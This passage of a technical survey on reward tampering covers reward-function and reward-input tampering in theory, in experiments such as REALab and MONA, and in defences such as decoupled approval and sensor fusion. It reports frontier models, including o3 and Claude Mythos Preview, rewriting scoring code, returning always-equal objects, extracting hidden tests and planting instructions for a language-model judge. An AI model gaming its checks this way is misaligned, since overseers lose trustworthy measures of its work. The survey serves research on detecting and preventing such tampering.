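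Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks (the first row of the table) or diamonds (the middle row). Each of the three outcomes then has an expected reward of 0. Suppose also that the user's answer to a question is right 90% of the time. If the user says "diamonds", gathering the diamond has an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the user says "rocks", gathering the rocks has an expected reward of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6. The agent considers the two answers equally likely, so asking raises its expected reward from 0 to 1.2.

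Now suppose the agent could phrase the question so that the user always said "rocks". An agent that maximised whatever the user told it would ask it that way, because rocks could earn it 2 points and the diamond only 1. An agent trying to learn what the user really wants would gain nothing from this question, because the answer would be the same either way. Its belief would stay at 50% and its expected reward at 0. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it learns on average. The honest question also meets this condition, since a belief of 90% half the time and 10% the other half still averages 50%.

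In the grid, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers the diamond. If somebody added an information source that the agent knew to be unreliable, the agent would ignore it, which also gives it some protection against outsiders.

The guarantee is that the agent can want to influence the user's information only to make it more informative about what the user wants. This requires counterparts of the three assumptions. If a colleague fetched rocks whenever the user said "rocks", the agent could want the user to say it so that the rocks would be fetched. If the user's answer also revealed where the next diamond would appear, the agent might question the user to find that out. If praise itself earned points, the agent would try to get praise. Even when all three assumptions hold, wanting information can cause harm, for example if the agent forces the user to answer.

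A less obvious weakness is that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's answers relate to that reward. The designer has to specify the relationship. Designers often assume that users act more or less rationally towards what they want, but this doesn't describe answers that the agent or somebody else has corrupted. If the designer specifies that answers are 90% reliable however the agent asks, a single leading question can make the agent 90% sure that the user wants rocks. The opposite mistake is to treat genuine corrections as uninformative, which makes the agent ignore the user.

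With a counterfactual reward function, the designer doesn't have to specify this relationship. The designer chooses a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed that policy, and maximises the predicted function. In the grid, it predicts that the user would have set the parameters to reward diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. It gains nothing by flipping the real parameters, because it uses the predicted ones.

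The agent must first learn how the user makes corrections, and that correction process must work the same way in the imagined world as in the real one. The method can fail if the user changes their mind because of something the agent actually did. Suppose the agent cracks a diamond while pushing it, and the user tells it to leave diamonds alone. Under the harmless policy, the diamond would be intact and the user would not have given that instruction, so the agent carries on despite it.

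Both learning methods can take a lot of computing power, but they let the agent prepare for several things the user might turn out to want, and they may make it more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the methods with indifference, so that the agent learns what the user wants but has no motive to protect its way of learning. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a fixed reward function.

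All these remedies concern what an agent has reason to do given its stated objective. They assume that training gave the agent that objective, and Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave aside the case where it learned a different one.

### A model that grades itself

Developers increasingly train language models on the models' own assessments of their work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) begins by proving that an agent that can control its score will always do so under the following conditions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The agent can always take an action that manipulates the score and brings a reward of 1. Honest work brings at most r per step, where r < 1.

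Manipulating forever is worth:

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

No plan can be worth more, because no reward exceeds 1. An agent that does one step of honest work and then whatever is best therefore gets at most:

r + γ / (1 − γ)

The difference between the two is at least 1 − r, which is greater than zero, so each honest step lowers the value the agent can get, however much weight it gives to the future. For example, if γ is 0.9 and r is 0.8, manipulating is worth 10 and starting with an honest step is worth at most 9.8.

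The proof depends heavily on manipulation always being available and always succeeding. If each manipulation instead carried a 5% chance that someone would notice and end all later reward, constant manipulation would be worth about 6.9, compared with 8 for honest work at 0.8 per step. The lemma also describes the best policy, which training may not find.

To see whether training does find it, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

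- In Control, the model answered and received a reward based on an outside measure of its accuracy.
- In Honest, it also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward.
- In Selfgrade, its own grade was the reward.

Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade controls the reward. When Llama wrote summaries in Selfgrade, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In Control, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

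On summaries, the models overrated themselves even when a higher grade earned no reward. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest, so the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 gap. On the other two tasks, where the right answer is clearer, the Honest models showed almost no inflation or graded themselves too harshly. Controlling its own reward doesn't always stop a model from learning the task, since Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while still inflating its grades.

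The experimenters had given these models control of the reward, so the models didn't have to break into anything to change it. The experiment shows that models will learn to exploit such control within 500 rounds of ordinary training, at least when they are small and can manipulate the reward by writing a higher number.

It is harder to test whether a model is indifferent to having its objective changed. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in nine older safety gridworlds. None lets an agent edit its reward function, but in one the agent can avoid an interruption that would shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored almost perfectly on safety there because it didn't avoid the interruption. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it must have picked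 the object up. The same model might avoid the square if it understood what the square did, so good behaviour in a gridworld is weak evidence of indifference.

### Frontier models that alter their scoring code

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., June 2024) was an early demonstration of language models changing their own reward function. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, and the models occasionally went on to rewrite the code that calculated their reward. Evaluators have since caught much stronger models altering scoring code, which the evaluators had not tried to teach them to do.

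Some of the clearest cases are in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. While being tested on a set of programming problems, OpenAI's o3 replaced the function that evaluated solutions with one that always reported success. It then submitted the same trivial program for every problem and scored 100%. In another task, o3 left the scoring file unchanged but returned an object that counted as equal to anything, so every comparison the scorer made between this object and the right answer came out true.

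In April 2026, Anthropic reported similar behaviour in the system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic sampled 1,000 records of tests for dangerous capabilities, had another model flag suspicious ones, and reviewed 20 by hand. In two of the 20, Mythos Preview had hacked the scoring system so that it always returned perfect scores. In another four, the model found a way to cheat but decided against it on ethical grounds, in some cases accepting a score of zero. Anthropic was looking for deliberate underperformance, so these numbers don't measure how often the model alters scorers.

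Such plans also occur in training, where the score does become the reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces excerpts of OpenAI models' reasoning from an earlier study. In one, a model planned to make a verification step "always return true".

These cases differ from loophole use, in which the scoring code runs as written and the model finds an unintended way to satisfy it. Loophole use is well documented:

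- METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden tests and, in one task, source code that described the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software.
- Mythos Preview moved its calculations outside the part of a program that a test timed. The timer worked correctly but measured almost nothing.
- Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested coding models where the answer could not leak. Nearly all of them still searched for it, mostly on the hardest problems.

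*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it examined tried to cheat in some of its security tests. It counts any shortcut that the task should not permit as cheating, so the result does not show that every model alters scorers. METR also combines methods in its figures. It caught o3 reward hacking, by either method, in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on a second set, perhaps partly because the model could read the whole scoring function there. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) likewise gives a single count of runs in which an agent hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. The evidence therefore shows that frontier models sometimes alter their scoring code, but not how often.

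An agent can exploit a loophole and interfere with the measurement in the same task. When o3 was asked for a fast routine for a graphics processor, it exploited a loophole by finding the correct answer in the scorer's memory and returning it. It also interfered with the measurement by disabling the synchronisation that the scorer needed to time the routine.

Misunderstanding explains only some of this behaviour. When METR showed o3 its plan for that routine and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered no all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes. In one optimisation task, o3 planned to reward hack in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, and in 14 to 19 of 20 when METR added instructions such as "Please do not cheat".

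These tests don't quite fit the causal diagrams. METR doesn't train models on its scores, so no path led from the scoring code to a reward for o3. A model that maximised its actual reward would have had no motive to tamper. METR interprets o3's tampering as something it learned in training, where similar tricks had earned reward. A related possibility is that training teaches a model to satisfy graders in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users, developers and the grading program each preferred. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader when these preferences conflicted, and increasingly so as its training progressed. An agent that aims to satisfy graders may tamper with a score even when the score doesn't affect its reward.

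### Keeping the scorer out of reach

The practical equivalent of judging by the current reward function is to store a copy of the scorer before the agent starts and grade the result with it. If the copy runs as a separate program and accepts only plain data, neither of o3's alterations works. Replacing the evaluator doesn't affect the copy, and an object written to compare as equal to everything reaches it as an ordinary list of numbers. The stored copy also helps if an intruder or a disk error has changed the working one.

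This works only as long as the agent cannot reach the copy. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to stop sufficiently capable agents, so they also try to remove the motive to tamper. When a model does get past these protections, METR suggests fixing the scorer instead of penalising the model, because penalties also reward tampering that the monitor misses.

A clean copy of the scorer does not stop a model from finding the hidden answer, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks that scoring functions capture what the evaluator intended as well as resist subversion. A clean copy also gives little protection when the scorer is a language model, because a model can put instructions in the text the scorer reads, and a fresh copy would receive them too. In a few cases, an earlier version of Mythos Preview tried to influence a language-model judge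 this way after the judge repeatedly rejected its work. Anthropic thinks this particular attempt would have fooled few models.

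## Agents that can change what the reward function sees

Protecting the scoring program's code does not prevent reward-input tampering, in which an agent changes the input the program scores. If the delivery robot tapes a photograph of a full shelf over its own camera lens, the program runs exactly as written and counts parcels that aren't there.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe an imaginary device that they call the delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent and runs a small program, d, on each observation that passes through:

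o = d(o_e)

Here o_e is the observation the world sends and o is the one the agent receives. The agent writes d itself, as part of its action. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI, would reprogram it:

- The reinforcement-learning agent would. Its reward is part of its observation, so it has the box replace every reward with 1, the maximum.
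- The goal-seeking agent wants to receive certain observations as soon as possible, so it has the box produce them.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores by predicting its next observation, so it has the box output something easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and it does not consistently use the box.

The knowledge-seeking agent differs because an observation rules out a world only if that world would not have produced it. Real observations can therefore rule out some of the worlds that contain a delusion box, but the output the agent programmed can't, because all of those worlds would produce it.

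The other agents need some confidence that the box exists before they use it. If r̄ is the average reward from honest work, the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1 / (2 − r̄), and may use it sooner. For an r̄ of 0.8, that threshold is about 83%. The goal-seeking agent halves the value of a goal for each step of delay, so it can need far less confidence. If honest work takes five steps and the box takes one, a probability above 1/16 is enough.

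The reinforcement-learning agent has to fake only its reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau argue that this could make it behave like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Once it receives a reward of 1 at every step, it can lose reward only if something replaces its program.

Most of these results are arguments rather than full proofs, and the result about the knowledge-seeking agent assumes that the agent already knows its environment. That agent would also be of little use in a warehouse, because its goal is not to deliver parcels.

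### A changeable link between world and observation

Everitt and colleagues, whose grid of rocks and diamonds showed how an agent can tamper with its reward function, model this second kind of tampering in a similar way. The observation depends on the state of the world, S, and on a parameter that the agent may be able to change:

O_t = O(S_t; Θ_t)

Some changes to Θ are harmless. A robot that turns its head changes how its picture relates to the room, but the designer expects this. Tampering means pushing Θ outside the range the designer intended. This definition concerns the relationship between the picture and the features that matter for the task, such as the parcels on the shelf. A definition based on the whole state of the world would miss a photograph placed in front of the camera, because the camera would still show whatever is in front of it.

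In the new version of the grid, the agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it. It earns reward for each diamond in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on one square adds a fake diamond to the view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a lens. Trying to add a fifth fake clears them all. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, without moving the real diamond.

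These fakes also hinder the agent, because it uses the same view to find its way. A delivery robot with one camera would likewise have a reason not to cover it if it needed the camera for its next delivery. If the designer gives the scoring program its own camera, the robot can cover that one and still see where it is going, so the incentive to tamper becomes stronger. The separate camera may still be a good idea, but only if the robot cannot reach it.

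### Rewards that depend on the whole history

The reward in this grid depends only on the latest picture. It could instead depend on the agent's history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. The reward for taping a photograph over the lens could then differ from the reward for putting a parcel on the shelf, even if both produce the same picture.

Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function of this kind exists whenever some fixed, non-random policy reliably does the task. The designer can reward the agent for following that policy and give it nothing otherwise. In the grid, this means rewarding it for going one step up, then to the right, and then stopping. But a designer who knows the correct moves can program them directly, without a learning agent. A useful reward function would have to recognise success however the agent achieved it, and the proof doesn't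 show how to build one.

A history-based reward also can't prevent tampering with the reward function itself. Once the agent has installed a new function, the old one no longer determines whether the agent is rewarded.

### Rewards that depend on beliefs

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes rewarding the agent for what it believes about the world. The agent first learns a model q of its environment, then scores a history h by averaging over the hidden states that could lie behind it:

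u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Each z is one possible history of hidden states, and u_q is the score of that history. Suppose the delivery robot's reward is the probability it assigns to a parcel being on the shelf, and that probability starts at 0.5. If the robot tapes a photograph over the lens, its model no longer treats the picture as evidence, so the reward stays at 0.5. If it puts a parcel on the shelf, the reward rises to nearly 1.

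In Hibbard's example, three hidden on-off variables cycle through seven combinations, with a 1% chance of an irregular step each time. The agent observes two of them and scores a point when its action matches the third. It can also replace both observations with values of its choice. If it leaves them alone, it can infer the third variable from its previous observation. If it replaces them, it has to extrapolate the cycle from memory, and irregular steps gradually make its guesses no better than chance. Hibbard proves that this agent does not replace its observations.

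The proof covers only this example, not a broad class of agents. It also depends on the irregular steps. If the cycle never varied, an agent that had learned it could score perfectly without looking, so it would have no reason to protect its view.

Everitt and Hutter (2016) agree in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a utility function over the world's inner state has no incentive to delude itself directly. But if it is still learning which utility function is right, it may use false observations to steer the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy.

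A belief-based reward also needs a way to read the agent's beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence that the shelf is full as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the old format would reward the agent for believing the shelf is empty. An agent that plans for such changes may try to stop its designers from updating its model, just as the protective agent in the grid defended its reward function. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can avoid this motive by planning as if it will keep its current model, as long as nothing else in the world can read that model. Even then, the agent may find beliefs that the reward function misreads.

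In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges that the method needs an accurate model of the environment, but argues that a bad model causes simpler disasters than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. This argument is fair for ordinary mistakes, but weaker when someone has tampered with the sensors, because the agent learns its model from those sensors.

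### Two worlds with the same history

A belief comes from the history, so it cannot contain information that the history lacks. If f turns a history h into a belief, a belief-based reward is R(f(h)), which is also a function of h. Two worlds that produce the same history must therefore produce the same reward. Hibbard makes a related point in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*: a utility function based on a learned model has to be a function of the entire history, because the model is.

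Suppose a thief tapes the photograph over the robot's lens before the robot starts up. The robot then receives the same observations as it would with an uncovered lens and a full shelf, so any reward computed from its history or its beliefs is the same in both cases. The robot's own tampering is easier to deal with because its history includes the action that caused it. These methods can therefore remove an incentive for the robot to cheat, but they don't help it detect a thief who leaves no trace in its observations.

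In the grid of fake diamonds, the histories do differ. The agent starts with a clear view and can clear it again later, so keeping track of where the real diamond is helps a model be accurate. A designer can also give reward only when the history shows that the task is done, which encourages the agent to keep its view clear.

### Learning from corrupt rewards

An agent could also try to work out which of its rewards are false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study this with a corrupt-reward MDP. It is an ordinary Markov decision process with a corruption function C added, which turns the true reward in state s into the observed one:

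observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. This is worse than ordinary noise, because averaging many readings from the shower still gives 1.

Their no-free-lunch theorem covers the case where any reward function and any corruption function are possible. A policy's regret is the most true reward it could have earned minus the true reward it did earn. Under the theorem, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

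The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot has ten steps to spend in the shower or baking cakes, and it observes a reward of 1 for each step in the shower and 0 for each step baking. In the first world, these rewards are correct. In the mirror world, the true rewards are the reverse, but corruption swaps them, so the robot observes the same rewards in both worlds. If it spends k steps in the shower, it earns a true reward of k in the first world and 10 − k in the mirror world. The best possible total is 10 in each, so its regret is 10 − k in the first world and k in the mirror world. The larger of these is at least 5, half the worst possible regret of 10.

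The theorem is not surprising, since it allows the observed reward to be unrelated to the true one. More surprisingly, strong assumptions may not help. Suppose an agent can move freely among ten states, at most two of which are corrupt, and most of the states have fairly high true rewards. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward can still lose 0.9 points per step out of a possible 1, as much as an agent that simply tries to maximize observed reward. The state that looks best may be corrupt, and nothing the agent observes would reveal this.

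Some randomness can limit the damage. If 100 states look good and two of them are corrupt, an agent that picks one at random will be fooled 2% of the time. This works only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### Hearing about a place from somewhere else

An ordinary learner receives the reward for a state only while it is in that state, so if a corrupt state gives a falsely high reward, the learner gets no feedback from other states to correct it. In the 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues propose addressing this with decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about the reward for one state while it is in another. For instance, a supervisor could evaluate a situation that the agent isn't in, or the agent could learn from stories about what people value.

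Suppose the delivery robot visits two shelves and at each one receives a report on the value of both. Both reports give shelf 1 a value of 0 and shelf 2 a value of 1. If the robot knows that at most one shelf produces false reports, it can trust these values, because if either value were wrong, both reports would be false. With ordinary feedback, the robot would receive only the value of the shelf it was visiting, which would be 0 at shelf 1 and 1 at shelf 2. Either value could be wrong, so the true values might also be 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

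Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, it can get either a report from a state known to be safe or reports from more than 2q states. With two corrupt states, five reports are enough because at least three of them, a majority, will be correct.

This assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, as with glare at one shelf. But a photograph taped to the lens goes wherever the robot goes and corrupts every report from the camera. A persuaded or bribed supervisor would also give false reports everywhere, and if all the reports agreed, the robot could not tell them from true ones.

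### Rewards made of movable blocks

The theory leaves open whether agents that learn by trial and error tamper when they can. To test this, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a simulated three-dimensional world in which an agent collects apples. The agent receives its reward only through registers, which are objects in the same world that it can push, carry or throw.

The main kind of register consists of two blocks, a base and an offset block, and the stored number is the distance between them along one axis. If the base is at position 10, the simulator writes a reward of 3 by putting the offset block at 13. If the agent then pushes the offset block to 15, the stored number becomes 5, but the simulator corrects the block's position when it writes the next reward. If the agent instead pushes the base to 4, the stored number becomes 9, and every later reading is also 6 too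 high because the simulator keeps placing the offset block relative to the base's original position.

Kumar and colleagues describe this with a corrupt-feedback MDP, which extends the corrupt-reward version to other kinds of feedback. At each step the agent can submit a query K_t as well as taking an action. The supervisor's true answer is D_t+1, and the agent observes:

observed feedback = c(S_t+1, K_t, D_t+1)

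The corruption function c depends on the new state of the world, and therefore on what the agent has just done. In REALab, the simulated physics of the blocks determines c. The experimenters evaluate the agent with a separate score that it cannot tamper with, so they can measure both how well it does the task and how far its feedback differs from the truth.

### Asking about one action while taking another

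*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used REALab to test a remedy with two parts. The supervisor gives each action an approval score that takes its long-term consequences into account, so the agent needs to maximise only immediate approval. The agent also draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that answer.

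Suppose the supervisor gives "gather apples" an approval of 1 and "push the block" an approval of 0, but pushing the block adds 10 to any approval the agent receives. An agent that asks about the action it takes receives 1 for gathering and 10 for pushing, so it learns to push. Now suppose the agent chooses the action it asks about and the action it takes independently, with gathering and pushing equally likely each time. It pushes the block half the time, which adds 5 on average to every answer. It then receives 6 on average when it asks about gathering and 5 when it asks about pushing. Gathering is still ahead by 1, as it would be without tampering.

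The general proof concerns policy gradients, a family of methods that make an action more likely in proportion to its feedback. For a query k and a corruption of size c, the average update is:

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

Here δ is the true approval and π(k | s) is the probability of choosing k in state s. We can separate the two averages in the last term because the agent chose its action and its query independently. The average of ∇ log π is always zero, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and any changes in them cancel out. The corruption therefore disappears from the average update.

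In the test, small apples were worth 1 point and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Each approval method came in two forms, one based on policy gradients and one on Q-learning:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard reinforcement learning** | 78% | 1.0 |
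| **Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector** | 84% | 1.2 |
| **Approval of the action taken (Q-learning)** | 26% | 9.5 |
| **Decoupled approval (Q-learning)** | 12% | 11.9 |
| **Approval of the action taken (policy gradients)** | 18% | 13.4 |
| **Decoupled approval (policy gradients)** | 6% | 13.7 |
| **Standard, with a reward it cannot reach** | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain, for example by bumping into them. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. Much of the improvement came from approval alone. An agent that maximised immediate approval gathered apples as intended and tampered only when its route took it up to a register. The detector failed because the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, which often didn't trigger it.

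The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to every answer, whatever the agent asks, so that it cancels. The source can be the agent, an intruder or a fault. If the agent persuades the supervisor that pushing blocks is a good idea, the corruption affects answers about pushing more than others, and it no longer cancels. A block jammed in one position makes every answer the same, which leaves the agent with nothing to learn from. The supervisor in the experiment was a neural network trained beforehand on rewards that no agent could corrupt. A human supervisor would be slower and less accurate.

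### An agent that can block the camera

Tampering can also take several steps of preparation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per step, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box enter the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, the camera doesn't see the other go in, so the episode continues and the agent can score with both.

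Suppose the honest solution takes 10 steps and blocking the camera takes 30. The honest solution then earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 points, while blocking the camera earns 2 − 0.30 = 1.70. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over the episode, so it favours blocking the camera.

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent chooses each action to maximise its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. It gets no credit for rewards that arrive later. Pushing a box towards the camera loses 0.01 points and doesn't look useful to an overseer who expects the agent to put one box in the hole, so the overseer can discourage the move without recognising it as cheating.

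In the grid, the MONA agent did not learn to block the camera. When the researchers trained it with a longer time horizon, it began to do so. They also added random errors to the approval, so the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task. Even with large errors, they still found a setting at which it performed well and left the camera alone.

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent can have a motive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It can therefore still have a motive to mislead the overseer about its current action, or to tamper if it can do so in one action. In REALab, for example, agents that maximised immediate approval still tampered by grabbing a register when they were next to one. Decoupling helped with this, so MONA and decoupling cover different cases.

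The overseer must also judge actions by predicting their results, without seeing the actual results. In another test, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan. Nationality predicted the right answer, so using it would raise the score. When the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided from each rewritten application, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites. A warehouse manager would bring back the incentive to tamper in the same way by approving camera movements because the parcel count then went up.

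The drawback of this restriction is that a MONA agent won't learn good strategies whose value its overseer can't recognize. An example is move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which initially looked like a blunder to top players.

### A reward with a limit

Another proposal is to cap how much an agent can gain from a signal, so that faking it isn't worth much. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this in a small grid where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent has three needs: to explore, to grasp things and to open things. Each starts at 0.5 and grows slowly until a suitable event relieves it. The agent's drive, D, is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At each step, the agent earns the amount by which its drive fell:

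reward at step t = D_t − D_t+1

The agent earns up to 1 further point for reaching the goal, with a larger reward for arriving sooner. In some runs, Metoyer also gave the agent an action that reset all its needs to zero. Using this action is reward-input tampering because the needs are inputs to the reward function.

The agent can never earn more than 0.75 from its needs. When the rewards for an episode of T steps are added up, everything in the middle cancels:

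(D_0 − D_1) + (D_1 − D_2) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D_0 − D_T

D_T cannot be negative, so the total is at most D_0, or 0.75. Resetting the needs repeatedly cannot raise this limit. A reset at the start earns the full 0.75. If each need then grows to 0.2, the drive rises to 0.12 and the agent loses 0.12, so another reset only earns back that amount. Discounting later rewards, as the training did, cannot raise the total above 0.75 either.

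An agent that never reaches the goal therefore earns at most 0.75, however often it resets its needs. Metoyer found the shortest solution for each of 200 layouts and calculated that, with one or two resets along the way, it would earn at least 1.46 on every layout. The best policy tampers but also reaches the goal.

The trained agents did much worse. With the reset action, 2 of 80 learned to solve the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The agents that failed earned about 0.7, less than half of what was available. In a second task, none of the 20 agents learned to solve it with the reset action, while all 20 did without it.

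The incentives can't explain this, because giving up on the task is a losing strategy under the reward as written. The reset action kept the learning algorithm from finding the better policy. The agents had not settled on an effective way of cheating. Their choices stayed almost as varied as random ones, with a median entropy between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four sets of runs, compared with 1.95 for choosing among seven actions at random. They pressed the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, depending mainly on how fast their needs grew, while a random agent would press it on about 14%. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes.

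One likely reason is that the needs normally guide the agent, since picking up the key and opening the door both earn reward. After a reset there is little need left to relieve, so these steps earn almost nothing. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one comparison 11 of 20 agents solved the task with no reward for needs, while only 1 of 20 solved it when agents could reset their needs. With the needs and no reset, all 20 succeeded.

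A causal influence diagram would not have predicted this failure, because it doesn't show which policy training will find. The evidence is limited to one learning algorithm and two small tasks, and Metoyer didn't calculate the returns from solving the tasks until after the experiments. The result still means a designer can't rely on a cap alone to make a signal safe.

Penalising the reset worked better. With a penalty of 0.01 points per press, 3 of 20 agents solved the task, and with 0.1 points all 20 did, although seven still pressed it at least once per episode on average. Metoyer could penalise tampering because a single known action caused it. The delivery robot has no such action, because it also turns its camera during normal work. A designer who wanted to penalise only the turns that tamper with what the reward function sees would first have to recognise them.

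## Checking sensors against one another and against the agent's own actions

A single camera picture doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the camera. To check, a designer can compare the picture with other sensors' readings, a model of how the world changes, or what the agent has just done. Engineers developed most of these checks for industrial machinery, and each relies on something the tamperer cannot reach or doesn't know.

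### Combining several readings

Suppose three sensors measure the distance from the delivery robot to a shelf, and each reports a range that should contain the true distance. The ranges are [8, 12], [11, 13] and [14, 15] metres. No distance is in all three ranges, so at least one sensor is wrong.

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) gives a rule for combining the ranges reported by n sensors when at most f are faulty. A working sensor's range contains the true value, so the true value must be in at least n − f of the ranges. The combined range runs from the smallest value that is in at least n − f ranges to the largest. For example, if at most one of three distance sensors is faulty, the true distance must be in at least two of their ranges. If the first two ranges overlap only from 11 to 12 and the third is [14, 15], the combined range is [11, 12] and the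 third sensor must be faulty.

Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, gives a computer-checked proof that the combined range always contains the true value. However, a tiny change in one reading can change the combined range a lot. If the third sensor reported [13.01, 15], the combined range would still be [11, 12], but if it reported [13, 15], the value 13 would be in two sensors' ranges and the combined range would grow to [11, 13]. Rushby generally prefers a later rule by Schmid and Schossmaier, which avoids such jumps.

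A faulty sensor can also report a range that is much too wide. Suppose two correct sensors report [8, 12] and [11, 15], and a faulty one reports [0, 100]. The combined range is then [8, 15], wider than that of either correct sensor. Marzullo shows that four sensors are enough to prevent this when one is faulty. In general, preventing it requires that fewer than a third of the sensors be faulty. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) simulated ten sensors and found that the rule performed well as long as no more than a third were faulty.

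### When half or more of the readings are false

Suppose five thermometers hang in the warehouse's cold store, which is at 4 °C. If an intruder makes two of them report 20 °C, the majority still gives the correct temperature. If the intruder makes a third report 20 °C as well, the majority reading is wrong.

No rule can correct this, because the intruder could produce the same five readings by changing the first two thermometers in a store at 20 °C. With four thermometers, two false ones are enough to produce a tie. A designer who allows for three faulty thermometers out of five can still use Marzullo's rule, which gives [4, 20]. That range contains the true temperature, but the intruder can make it as wide as they like. If the three false thermometers reported 60 °C, the range would be [4, 60].

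If sensors fail independently, as Marzullo assumes, a majority will rarely fail at once by accident. If each thermometer has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that at least three of the five are faulty is about 1 in 100,000. But a single power surge, or an intruder with access to the warehouse's network, could affect all five. Different kinds of sensors are less likely to share a weakness. For example, Marzullo points out that a pressure gauge can serve as a thermometer, because the pressure of a gas depends on its temperature.

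Drones that check their positions against one another have a similar weakness, according to *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026). If false satellite signals shift every drone's apparent position by the same amount, the distances between the drones still look right. A drone can instead compare its satellite position with a prediction from its other onboard sensors. Such a monitor could detect a gradual shift, but it raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack.

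### Using a model of how things change

Sensors that measure different things can check one another if the designer knows how those things are related. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, work out how many compromised sensors such a system can tolerate. They describe it with two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

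Here x is the state of the system, and the matrix A describes how it changes from one step to the next. The readings y depend on the state through the matrix C. The attacker adds e to the readings, which can be as large as they like but is zero for every sensor they don't control.

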